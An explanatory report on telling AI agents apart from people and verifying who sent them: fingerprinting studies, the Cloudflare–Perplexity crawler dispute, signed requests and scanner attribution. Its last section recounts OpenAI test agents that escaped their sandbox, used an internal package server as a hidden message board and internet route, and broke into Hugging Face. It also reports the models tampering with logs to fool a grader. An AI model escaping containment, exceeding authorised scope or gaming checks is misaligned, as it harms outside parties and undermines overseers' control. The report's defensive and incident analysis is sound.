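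The browser's maker then released an update. The carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt it, but this traffic went from almost none to around 98% on the new version in about 48 hours. A single operator updating its own fleet of cloud browsers would explain the jump. The match with the launch date makes the new agent the likely source but doesn't prove it. Cequence classed more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious, and the traffic continued under monitoring. The completed multi-factor authentication suggests that customers cooperated, but a thief could have tricked a customer into handing over a code.

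### Typing, scrolling and pointer movement

Identifying agents by their behaviour gives the best laboratory results. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and writing a forum reply. They ran each of seven agents on it 1,000 times; the agents included ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet and Meta's Manus. For comparison, 56 students completed the same tasks on their own computers, for a total of 546 runs. A script recorded each visitor's browser traits, key presses, scrolling and pointer movements.

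Pointer movement distinguished agents from people most clearly. A person's pointer produces a continuous stream of positions, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to each target and clicked. The agents also scrolled in jumps, and some went directly to the element they needed.

Typing patterns helped distinguish the agents. ChatGPT Agent, Comet and OpenAI's Atlas pasted whole passages, and Claude for Chrome normally filled in a field without pressing any keys. Manus pressed keys about 1.4 milliseconds apart, far faster than any student, but held each one down for about 53 milliseconds. Skyvern inserted the start of a long text at once and typed only the last 20 characters. ChatGPT Agent was also identifiable because it sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but pasted with the Control key, which Mac users don't use for pasting.

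The same list contains a warning about false alarms. A password manager also fills in a field without key presses, and a person using a touchscreen moves no pointer. The comparison group consisted of undergraduates at one university, so the experiment doesn't show how often other people's habits would resemble an agent's.

Kang and colleagues rank human behaviour as relatively hard to fake, and harder than a name, because the imitator has to reproduce pauses, reading times and small movements. They rank the encrypted connection as harder still, because faking it means rebuilding part of the browser's software. That ranking fits software that has to imitate a browser, but an agent that runs Chrome on its user's laptop has a genuine connection without any extra work. Kang and colleagues did not test any agent that was trying to look human, and Wang and colleagues found no sign that the agents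 they tested actively evaded detection in their standard settings. Both sets of results therefore describe agents that had not yet adapted to this kind of monitoring.

### From laboratory scores to real traffic

The table compares the three experiments by F1 score, which combines the share of each kind of visitor that a classifier finds with the share of its identifications that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

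| Evidence | Fayolle and colleagues | Kang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | 0.54 | Not scored | Not scored |
| Encrypted connection | 0.42 | 0.74 | Not scored |
| Request headers | Scored with browser traits | 0.79 | Not scored |
| Browser traits | 0.93 | Not scored | 0.82 |
| Timing of requests | Not scored | 0.85 | Not scored |
| Behaviour on the page | Not scored | 1.00 | 1.00 |
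| All evidence combined | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Combining layers clearly helps, but the scores near 1 come from classifiers that chose among a few visitors they had already seen, on websites built for the test.

The human visits used for comparison also came from only a few computers. Fayolle and colleagues collected all of theirs on their own two Linux computers. Kang and colleagues had their 30 volunteers use a research team laptop to protect the volunteers' privacy. A classifier could therefore score well on the connection and browser layers by learning to recognise those computers. When Kang and colleagues removed the traits most closely tied to a particular computer, the score for recognising humans by their connections fell from 0.97 to 0.84.

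Some of the behavioural evidence is also specific to the test site. Kang and colleagues gave every agent the same seven pages to visit in a fixed order. Four of the six agents skipped the exercise on the last page in all 30 runs, and the classifier's inputs included which pages a visitor had opened. Skipping that exercise helps identify an agent on the test site, but a shop or a bank would have to find out which habits identify agents on its own site.

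Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third. Its score using behaviour alone fell from almost 1 to between 0.63 and 0.80. With browser traits added, the score stayed above 0.93, but the test visits came from the same agents on the same computers as the training visits.

Agents also change, sometimes in the middle of a study. Fayolle and colleagues noticed changes in several tools over four months of work, and Wang and colleagues saw ChatGPT Agent's browser traits change. Agents with the same name behaved differently in different experiments. Skyvern typed the end of its texts key by key in Wang and colleagues' experiment but pressed no keys in Kang and colleagues'. ChatGPT's agent pasted text in one of these experiments and typed it character by character in the other. The teams used different versions or products, so a site relying on one study's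 findings could fail to recognise the agent tested in the other. A user's instructions can have the same effect. Claude for Chrome switched to typing when Wang and colleagues' prompt told the agents not to paste.

Wang and colleagues also turned on two of Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots and sent the agents to the protected site. Cloudflare stopped only Manus, and the other six agents completed their tasks. The researchers' own classifier recognised all seven, but the comparison favours it because they had trained it on these agents, whereas the free controls mainly target known crawlers. Manus appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably stopped it because it identified itself. Cloudflare also blocked some requests from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, but these were separate from the visits that Claude and Comet made from the researchers' own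 computers.

Detection also has to happen early enough to be useful. Kang and colleagues' combined score was only a little above 0.6 after three requests. Wang and colleagues needed about a minute of activity for their best results, and about three minutes when they used behaviour alone. A scanner that requests one .env file and leaves gives a site neither three requests nor a minute of activity.

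### Recognising the model behind an agent

Fingerprinting usually identifies an agent's model together with the software around it, called the harness. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested whether a website could identify the model alone. They ran 14 models in the same harness, giving each 1,050 tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon while a script recorded clicks, scrolling, key presses and timing.

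The classifier reached an average F1 score of about 0.75, where guessing would give about 0.07. Scores for individual models on individual sets of tasks ranged from 0.45 to 0.96. Timing was the most useful evidence, in particular how long a model waited before acting and how much its pauses varied. Random delays between actions lowered the classifier's score, but training it on delayed visits largely restored it. A standard set of browsing instructions also lowered the score, from 0.92 to 0.44 in one test with four models, and retraining raised it to 0.96.

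The result depends heavily on the harness. With six models, a classifier trained on one harness and tested on another scored between 0.10 and 0.21, about as well as guessing. Training on both harnesses restored the score to between 0.74 and 0.81. Moving the classifier between Wikipedia and Amazon also reduced its score to below 0.30, so a site would need examples from its own pages and from each harness its visitors use.

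A site using the classifier would also need long visits. The average score was 0.27 after 10 recorded actions, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. The classifier also had trouble flagging models missing from its training data as unknown. It did somewhat better than chance for most of them, but worse than chance on three of the four sets of tasks for ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite, which had the best single score of any model when included in the training data. A site can retrain the classifier within seconds, but only after collecting visits it knows came from the new model.

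The experiment included no human visits, so it assumes that the site already knows its visitor is an agent. Lugoloobi and colleagues see the method mainly as a risk to users, because a hostile site could choose an attack known to work against the visitor's model. A damaged site could use the method to decide which vendor to ask for account records, though many thousands of customers may use the same model.

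### Cloudflare, Perplexity and rented browsers

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of hiding its crawlers. The dispute shows how a visitor's traits can point to a browser that several companies use. Corral, Singhal and colleagues set out Cloudflare's case in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. Customers had complained that Perplexity could still read their pages after they had blocked both of its declared crawlers. Cloudflare registered several new domains that no search engine had indexed, barred all bots in robots.txt and added firewall rules against Perplexity's crawlers. When its staff then asked Perplexity about the sites, the answers contained details of their content.

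According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, a visitor identifying itself as Chrome on a Mac took over. It came from addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges and switched between networks. Cloudflare attributed 3 to 6 million requests a day to this visitor, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared crawler, and said it had recognised the traffic with machine learning and network signals. It removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the traffic. In the same test, ChatGPT's fetcher stopped when robots.txt disallowed access or it received a block page, and Cloudflare saw no further attempts under other names.

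In *Agents or Bots?* (2025), published the next day, Perplexity attributed the disputed behaviour to a third-party service that it used only occasionally. It also argued that fetching a page to answer a question a user has just asked differs from crawling the web in bulk, and that Cloudflare's systems could not tell the two apart. Search Engine World's *Perplexity Says an Agent isn't a Bot* observed that this response reframed Cloudflare's central charge without disputing it.

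Companies can rent such browsers from providers like Browserbase and Hyperbrowser, which TollBit describes as running browsers in the cloud for other companies' agents. Whichever customer is using them, these browsers usually appear to a website as an ordinary visitor using Chromium, the open-source software on which Chrome is built. Some AI companies also have others do at least part of their scraping, according to Akamai, which runs website delivery and security services.

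The two companies' claims are partly compatible. Cloudflare's experiment is strong evidence about what happened on its own test sites. Nobody else had an obvious reason to visit unpublicised domains just after Cloudflare's staff had asked Perplexity about them, so the visitor was very probably fetching the pages for Perplexity, whether Perplexity or a supplier ran the browser. Either way, a site owner who had refused Perplexity access had grounds for complaint.

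The daily total is weaker evidence because Cloudflare got it by matching traits across tens of thousands of domains, without asking a controlled question before each visit. If other companies rented the same browsers, their visits could match too. Wang and colleagues saw this mistake in their laboratory. On a Mac, Atlas, Browser Use and Claude had the same browser traits, and the classifier labelled many Browser Use and Claude visits as Atlas because most of its examples with those traits came from Atlas.

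Cloudflare did not publish the details of its matching method, and Perplexity's explanation leaves unclear how many of the 3 to 6 million requests were its own. The browser supplier's customer records could show the number. Each company also had a commercial interest in its version of events, since Cloudflare sells tools for blocking AI crawlers and Perplexity depends on reading other people's pages.

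### Who sent the visitor, and why

A shop that correctly identifies a visitor as Comet or ChatGPT Agent still doesn't know who sent the agent, with what authority or for what purpose. A cryptographic signature can prove the agent's name but not these other facts. HUMAN Security, which sells bot protection, gives an example in its *2026 State of AI Traffic and Cyberthreat Benchmark* (2026) of an agent that browses products rapidly and completes a purchase, which could be a customer's shopping assistant or part of an automated fraud.

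In Cequence's data, the share of visits by established agents that involved signing in, booking, buying or managing an account rose from 1.4% in May 2026 to 13% in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Meta's Muse agent did so in 51% of its visits during its first 30 days. A site that treats every agent at its sign-in page as suspicious will therefore stop a growing number of customers. Cequence recommends saving extra checks for payments, changes of payee and changes to who controls an account, where a mistake does the most harm. Such a check can ask the account holder to confirm the step, which directly tests whether the agent has permission.

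Cequence reports blocking 3.51 million requests in 31 days during a login campaign against a consumer technology brand, and describes them as a coordinated attack by AI agents and automated tools. About 82% of the traffic scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection, and Cequence stopped it by analysing behaviour. *When AI Agents Become Bots* (Harrell, 2026), an article by Cequence's director of product marketing, seems to describe the same 31 days but traces the traffic to an open-source software library that AI assistants used, and says it did not come from a criminal botnet. By either account, the brand had not authorised the logins, so it had reason to block them. The pattern of requests could not show whether the people behind them were attackers or customers whose assistants used an unofficial route.

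## Signed requests and scanners that announce themselves

An operator that wants websites to recognise its agent can sign the agent's requests, instead of leaving websites to judge it by its typing or network address, which were never meant as proof. Cloudflare proposed a method for this, Web Bot Auth, in May 2025. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), companies were using it in production months before the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, had a draft of its own. An IETF working group adopted a draft on 1 September 2026, and its details may still change.

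### One request, step by step

Web Bot Auth builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a general 2024 standard for signing parts of a web request. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the extra rules for agents. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google.

The operator first creates two linked keys. It signs with the private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes the public key, which lets anyone check a signature but not make one. The public key goes in a file called a key directory, normally at a fixed path on a web domain the operator controls.

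Suppose OpenAI's browsing agent opens a product page at a shop. Before sending the request, the agent's software assembles a short text from the shop's domain name and the domain where OpenAI publishes its keys. It adds the time of signing, an expiry time, a code computed from the public key, and a tag that marks the signature as Web Bot Auth. It signs this text with the private key and attaches three headers to the request.

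| Header | Contents | What the shop does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The web address that leads to the operator's keys | Finds the public key |
| Signature-Input | A list of the signed parts, the two times, the key's code and the tag | Rebuilds the text that the agent signed |
| Signature | The signature itself | Checks it against the rebuilt text |

The shop's server, or a service such as Cloudflare in front of it, checks that the signature is fresh. It fetches the key directory over an encrypted connection, unless it already has a recent copy, and picks the key whose code matches. Then it rebuilds the signed text from the request as it arrived and checks the signature against it. The check fails if someone altered a signed part on the way or if another key made the signature.

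The server has to look up each key by both its code and the address that published it. Otherwise, an attacker could publish a key on their own domain, wait for the shop to store it, and then sign a request with that key while naming OpenAI's domain. The server would find the attacker's key by its code, accept the signature and credit the request to OpenAI.

Sometimes the server can't complete the check, for example because the key directory is offline. Meunier and Major advise recording such a request as "unverified" and keeping it separate from requests with a false signature, because a failed key download is not evidence about the sender.

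If a signature covers only the shop's domain name, anyone who copies it can attach it to a request for any page on that domain until it expires. The draft recommends a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* includes a sample request from OpenAI's earlier agent Operator, with a signature that expires after one hour. Cloudflare's guide for operators, *Web Bot Auth*, suggests that a minute is often enough. An agent can also sign the page's path and a digest of any data it sends, which makes a copied signature much less useful, but the draft doesn't require either.

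A stolen private key is more serious. The draft has no way to revoke a key, so the operator can only remove it from the directory and wait for every site to refresh its copy. The draft's sample directory lets sites keep a copy for a day. With that setting, a thief could keep signing as the agent for up to a day after the operator discovered the theft.

### Signatures compared with address checks

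Sites already check crawlers against published address ranges. They can also use reverse DNS, in which the operator registers a name for each of its addresses. The site looks up the name for an address, checks that it belongs to the operator's domain, and then checks that the name resolves to the same address. The last step is necessary because whoever controls an address can register almost any name for it.

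Both checks tie an agent to particular machines. Meunier and Major point out that cloud addresses have several layers of ownership. The cloud company lists an address as its own and the agent's operator lists it too, but little connects either list to the business renting the machine. Operators can buy their own addresses, but these are expensive and may carry a bad reputation from earlier use. Nottingham (2026), in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, adds that an operator that has to change addresses loses its reputation, and that a site blocking one address also blocks everyone else who uses it.

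| | Address check | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator needs | Stable addresses and an up-to-date list or registered names | A key pair and a web address for the public key |
| When the agent moves to another host | The operator changes its list, and sites have to notice | Nothing changes |
| How an impostor could pass | By getting a machine on a listed address | By stealing the key, or copying a signature before it expires |
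| Requests it can be applied to | All of them | Only those that the operator signs |

The last row is why Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* tells site owners to keep checking IP addresses, reverse DNS and user-agent strings as well as signatures. Google signs only some of the requests from Google-Agent, the name its user-directed agents give.

Address checks and signatures help little with agents that run on their users' computers, such as Perplexity's Comet. A vendor can't safely put its private key in a program it gives to millions of customers, because any of them could extract it. Signing therefore suits agents that run on the vendor's servers.

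### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that someone with a key published at a certain web address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. An attacker can register a domain that resembles OpenAI's, publish a key there and sign every request correctly. A site therefore needs a list of addresses it has reason to trust. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes that each signer also publish a card with its identity, purpose and expected request rate. The card would help a site contact the operator, but because the operator writes it, a dishonest one could describe a credential scanner as a price-comparison service.

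Suppose the shop receives a correctly signed request from OpenAI's agent to change the delivery address on an account. The customer may have asked for the change, a thief with the customer's password may have asked for it, or a web page with hidden instructions may have hijacked the agent. The signature would be valid in all three cases, so the shop can't use it to distinguish them. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares the identity layer to learning who is knocking without learning whether to open the door. The signature doesn't even prove that an AI model took part, because, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out, a simple script can use an authenticated agent identity too.

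The signature does give the shop a verified domain and the exact time of signing. Until OpenAI deletes its logs, the shop can use these to ask it which session made the request.

Signatures could also have helped in the dispute over Perplexity and its rented browsers. Under the draft, the agent's operator and the browser service can both sign a request, with the browser's signature covering the agent's. The site can then see that the browser forwarded a request the agent had signed. Meunier and Major caution that this does not show that the agent's operator authorised the browser service to act for it. The method also depends on both companies wanting to identify themselves to the site.

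### Adding the user and the permission

Other schemes try to link the agent to a person and to what that person allowed. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a consultant's briefing for public services and businesses, recommends three checks before any important action. The service verifies the operator's signature and checks that the person's permission covers this exact action and hasn't been cancelled. Then it applies its own limits, such as a spending cap or asking the customer for a new confirmation. Loosemore includes these limits because a hijacked agent won't stay within its permission. They also catch misuse within the permission, such as a hijacked shopping agent that buys the wrong thing for an allowed amount.

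Payment companies have gone furthest in building such links. According to Rijo, Cloudflare worked with Visa and Mastercard in October 2025 to base two schemes for agent purchases, the Trusted Agent Protocol and Agent Pay, on the same signatures as Web Bot Auth. *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* (Srinivasan, 2026) notes that PayPal, Google and Amazon have launched their own protocols. A purchase is a natural place to record permission because the card issuer already deals with the customer and can ask for confirmation. That record would establish who allowed a payment, but most activity that alarms security teams involves no payment.

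An employer can issue identities to the agents used in its workplace. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards, describes a proposal to give each agent a certificate or token with a name that combines the organisation's domain and a path, much like a web address. The proposal builds on SPIFFE, a standard for naming programs. The company's services can look up the name and apply a policy to it, and a token that also names the user can show whom the agent was working for. An outside website gains little from the name unless it has agreed to trust the employer's certificates. The survey adds that an organisation can't identify its agents by their behaviour instead, because it varies too much.

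### Research scanners and hired testers

Many scanners have good reason to announce themselves, because their traffic looks much like that of intruders, who also begin by finding out which services answer. University researchers scan the whole public internet to count vulnerable devices, and companies such as Censys and Shodan scan it continuously and sell access to the results.

*Attribution of Internet Probes* (Vyncke, 2023), which the IETF published as RFC 9511, an informational document and not a standard, describes simple ways for a scanner's operator to explain its probes. The operator can place a file called probing.txt, which describes the measurement and gives a contact, on a web server at the scanning address or at the name registered for it. The operator can also put a link to the description, an email address or a phone number in the probe itself. Recipients read this information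 later, when investigating their logs, so the method requires no change to network equipment.

Contact details inside a probe are easy to fake, and an intruder could use them to direct complaints at an innocent university. Vyncke therefore advises recipients to disregard any attribution they cannot confirm. A file at the scanning address is better evidence because the sender had to control a machine there, but an intruder who had taken over that machine could have written the file.

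Established scanners add a registered name that identifies their organisation and a page that explains the scans and how to opt out. The developers of ZMap, a program that can scan the whole public internet from one computer, recommend both. They also recommend telling the administrators of the network the scan will run from, because those administrators will receive the complaints.

Vyncke's method is mainly for measuring the network. A scanner that examines web pages can sign its requests instead, and Cloudflare uses its own URL Scanner as the example in its signing instructions. Anyone can submit a URL to that service, so the signature identifies Cloudflare's scanner, not the person who requested the scan.

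Before starting work, a hired tester typically gives the client the source addresses, the dates and an emergency contact, so the client can check any alarm against them. A matching address is good evidence but not conclusive, because someone else may be able to send traffic from the same machine or cloud service. Nottingham observes that a site might not want to admit a vulnerability scanner on the basis of its address alone. An admitted scanner gets past defences that stop other visitors, so attackers have a reason to imitate it. A signature from a key that the two sides agreed on beforehand would be stronger evidence. Nottingham reports little controversy about this use but doubts whether it falls within the working group's remit.

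In a covert exercise, only a few people at the client are told in advance, so the analyst who gets the alarm may have to escalate it before it reaches someone who knows about the test.

Analysts can also look up an unfamiliar address in a threat-intelligence service. GreyNoise, which exposed the false crawlers, uses sensors around the internet to record who is scanning, and labels addresses as benign, malicious or unknown, among other categories. Scanners with a known operator and a harmless record, such as those of Censys, can receive the benign label. An address that scans everybody probably isn't targeting the analyst's company, so the label helps analysts set aside routine scans. It doesn't show whether anyone permitted a particular scan. A tester's newly rented server will probably have no label. An intruder may not need to scan either, since Shodan's customers can look up a company's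 exposed services without sending it any traffic.

### How widely agents sign

Published evidence on adoption mostly covers which companies use the protocol, with little on how much traffic is signed. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, a software vendor's list dated 22 August 2026, describes the protocol as running in production at several organisations but "still niche on the open web". OpenAI signs the requests of its ChatGPT agent, and Amazon's browser service for agents, Bedrock AgentCore, signs by default. Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai check signatures for the sites they serve. Google does not state what proportion of Google-Agent's requests it signs. wal.sh's *Bot Operator Contract Surface*, one person's analysis of a single website's logs in May 2026, sorted bots into four tiers by how well they could prove their identity and found only the two lowest in general use. One small site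 can't represent the web, but the finding is consistent with Lumar's rating.

Agents and sites do not yet all use the same version of the signing draft. The September draft requires signers to attach a label to the address in the Signature-Agent header. Cloudflare's guide, written for older drafts, lists the labelled form among the reasons a check will fail, but Google's documentation shows Google-Agent using it. Unless Cloudflare has updated its software since writing the guide, some correctly signed requests will fail its check, and a site that treats a failed signature as a sign of forgery would mistake genuine agents for impostors.

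### Attackers who do not sign, and honest visitors who cannot

An attacker gains nothing by signing requests with a traceable identity. Wang and colleagues call voluntary systems such as Web Bot Auth ineffective because not all browsing agents identify themselves. They are right if the aim is to find every agent. Meunier and Major have the narrower aim of letting honest operators build a lasting reputation, and they accept that anyone can abandon one address and start again under another.

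Signing could still expose some impostors, because a site could reject any unsigned visitor using the name of a vendor that signs every request. Google currently signs only part of its traffic, so an unsigned request claiming to be from Google-Agent may be real. An attacker can also get a genuine signature by opening an account with a vendor and giving its agent a harmful task, though the vendor would then have a customer record to search.

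If more operators sign their requests, sites may start to treat unsigned visitors as suspicious. Nottingham reports a concern that all bots might eventually have to authenticate, which would make it harder to introduce new ones and could affect accessibility tools and personal agents. Meunier and Major respond in their draft that a site can learn nothing about a sender from a missing signature, not even whether the sender is automated. They are right, since ordinary browsers don't sign requests and treating unsigned requests as suspicious would flag most human visits.

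A technical draft can't stop site owners from drawing the wrong conclusion, though. Loosemore's diagram for requests from agents reads "No signature, no entry". The briefing also acknowledges that many agents will arrive through the customer's browser and may be impossible to tell from the customer, so it limits important actions whoever performs them. That is the fairer policy, because an unsigned customer faces an extra question at checkout instead of being shut out of the shop.

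### Gatekeepers and privacy

Cloudflare wrote the original proposal, employs one of the draft's two editors and checks signatures for a large part of the web. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* calls signatures a good building block but objects that the design makes Cloudflare both the arbiter and the point of entry. The guide for operators partly supports this objection, since operators must register their key directories with Cloudflare and pass a review before their signed requests count as verified. Cloudflare also decides which bots stay on its verified list, and it has removed Perplexity.

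The protocol does not require this arrangement. Any site can fetch a key and check a signature without asking Cloudflare, and Akamai also offers the service. According to Akamai's *The new reality of automated traffic*, each customer decides whether to admit, challenge, delay or block verified agents. Cloudflare has also proposed a common format for lists of agents' key addresses, so that anyone could write a list and any site could import it. Open lists would weaken Cloudflare's position only if site owners chose among them. Most small sites will probably keep their provider's default settings, so the objection remains serious.

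The effect on users' privacy depends on who holds the key. When a vendor signs for all its customers with one key, a site learns which vendor sent the request but nothing about the customer. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* introduces a category for agents that act for end users and says that the signatures do not identify individual people. Rijo reports that Amazon plans customer-specific keys, which would let sites recognise the same business wherever its agents went. Meunier and Major warn against tying a key to one person, although their draft's example of a remote browser has an agent with Alice's name in its domain. Anyone who ran a personal agent that way would be recognisable on every site it visited.

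*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way for an agent to show that it has passed a check without revealing which agent it is. The agent's operator registers with an organisation that vets it, for example by confirming that it is a real company, and receives a digital endorsement. When the agent first visits a site, it presents a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that it holds a valid endorsement without disclosing the endorsement. The site then gives it a credential for a limited number of requests. The proof includes a code that stays the same for that agent and site during a set period, so the agent can't get a fresh allowance each time it runs out. The site can't tell apart agents vetted by the same organisation.

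This proposal would protect users and make it harder for a site or its provider to single out a competitor's agent. It would also make signatures much less useful after an incident. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that a site could no longer use the credential to block a particular agent, audit its conduct or admit a scanner the site had hired, and that attacks with stolen passwords would become harder to spot. The site would have to link visits by addresses and fingerprints instead. The proposal is an early draft that has not had significant security analysis.

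## The Hugging Face intrusion: a vendor's own test taken for a criminal attack

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing used leaked credentials and previously unknown software flaws to enter Hugging Face's production systems, where they copied credentials, source code and some private data. They left no signature or contact address, and Hugging Face had to work out who was responsible. It took the break-in for an attack and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI had records that would have explained the break-in, but did not make the connection until 20 July. The evidence also pointed to companies and private account holders whose machines and logins the agents had used without their knowledge.

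### What Hugging Face could infer from its logs

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion when a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts linked several of them. By the time it published its disclosure on 16 July, the company had concluded from its log of the intruder's actions that an autonomous agent framework had run the whole campaign. The actions came from many short-lived sandboxes (isolated computers), and the channel that controlled them kept moving between public services. The framework appeared to be built on a harness for security research.

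Hugging Face could not tell which model the agents used. It considered a hosted model whose safeguards someone had defeated, or an open-weight model without restrictions. Either would have meant that a hostile outsider was running the agents. In fact, a vendor was running its own models with safeguards switched off. That explanation fitted the log equally well, but Hugging Face had little reason to think of it. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation.

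The wrong assumption did little harm to the technical response. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials, as it would have had to whoever ran the agents. The assumption mattered more for the police. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, cites sources who said that Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI alerted the company. Reuters could not establish whether the FBI opened an investigation. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was still unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

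Several clues in the log were misleading. The control channel moved and the set of machines changed constantly, as investigators expect when criminals want to be hard to trace. OpenAI's description of its test environment suggests that both patterns came from the way the tests were set up. The test containers had no direct connection to the internet, so the agents had to pass commands and results through whatever public services they could reach. OpenAI also gave each run its own temporary container, which may account for some of the short-lived machines.

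Hugging Face also had to separate real damage from decoy activity, and it did not explain what the decoys were for. Some of the apparent decoys may have been hundreds of agents repeating one another's work, though analysts would normally read a decoy as an attempt to distract defenders. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tampered with their own outputs and message logs, mostly to fool their test's automatic grader. It found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers.

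The agents' choice of data was a better clue. They copied private files from CyberGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI models can exploit software flaws. These files would be of little use to a thief who sells stolen data, but they could help an agent taking a similar test. Together with the security-research harness, this suggested that the intrusion was part of somebody's evaluation. But the agents also collected credentials for databases, cloud services and the company's messaging platform, which would have been useful to a spy or an extortionist. Hugging Face's first disclosure mentioned only "a limited set of internal datasets", so outside readers could not have used the CyberGym clue.

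The techniques were the least helpful evidence for identifying who was behind the intrusion. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a commentary for security staff, describes the operator's speed and autonomy as new, but not its techniques.

### "Ours" and "allowed" at OpenAI

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that restrict its customers, to measure the most the models could do. The agents could install software only through an internal package server running Artifactory. They learned to leave messages for one another on this server and later to reach the internet through it.

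OpenAI's staff saw signs of this for weeks. The table draws on the technical report and on OpenAI's shorter account from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | One team knew, but the message board was not apparent to the leaders who handled the July outage |
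| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken over the package server | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data |
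| 19 July | An alert about unusual requests from accounts linked to the package server | Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs within six hours |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and found the connection |

The alert of 27 June matters most. It reported a port sweep, a scan for machines and services that respond. The responders correctly identified who was behind it two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. They also saw that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network.

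OpenAI gives no other reason for the advice to let the run continue, so knowing that the activity was its own seems to have been enough. The mistake is easy to understand, because a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. But OpenAI had set the agents to attack the software in their assigned tasks, and had not given them permission to scan the research network or take over the package server. To see the problem, the responders needed to compare the machines the agents were probing with the machines the test covered, because knowing who ran the agents could not show whether they had gone outside the test.

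Outsiders cannot check how clearly the agents' instructions set this limit, because OpenAI left the prompt out of its report, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The wording probably mattered, since OpenAI found in tests after the incident that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the harness and system prompt that customers get.

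Stopping the June run might not have protected Hugging Face. By then the agents had gained administrator access to the package server, which responders discovered only on 5 July. The responders then took much stronger measures, such as revoking credentials and blocking the flaw the agents had used. Agents reached the internet again by another route on 8 July, one day after the tests resumed. A stronger response in June would have helped only if it had led OpenAI to address the agents' tendency to leave their assigned tasks, as well as the flaw they had used.

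Information also failed to pass between groups at OpenAI. The team in May and the responders in June had both seen the message board, but OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the July outage were not aware of its existence or its importance. Four people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that it often runs several evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company and that other states have asked it to preserve documents.

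OpenAI now expects responders to pause an agent's activity if they can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is a false positive. This reverses the burden of proof, but a responder who counts "it's only our test" as a false positive could still repeat the June decision. A planned list of triggers should help more, because they would call for escalation even when OpenAI knows the agent is its own. The triggers include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to bypass another company's security.

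OpenAI also says its current monitoring, in which software reads the reasoning agents write as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI expanded this monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for. The June alert did reach responders, so earlier detection alone would not have been enough.

### The request that joined the two investigations

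On 17 July, OpenAI still saw itself as a possible victim of the Hugging Face break-in. The alert on 19 July didn't change that, because nothing yet connected it with Hugging Face. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside storage account that the agents had used. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them in response to its own intrusion. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a summary of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, this was when OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same event.

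The match was not proof by itself, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where an unrelated thief could have found them too. OpenAI does not say whether the two matching credentials were among those. Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. An unrelated intruder was very unlikely to have left all three traces. OpenAI went public the next day.

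The server's name was the most direct pointer to OpenAI in Hugging Face's evidence, although OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face found it or whether anyone there recognised it. An analyst who did recognise it could still have concluded that the attacker had also broken into OpenAI, which would have been partly right because the agents had taken over parts of OpenAI's own network.

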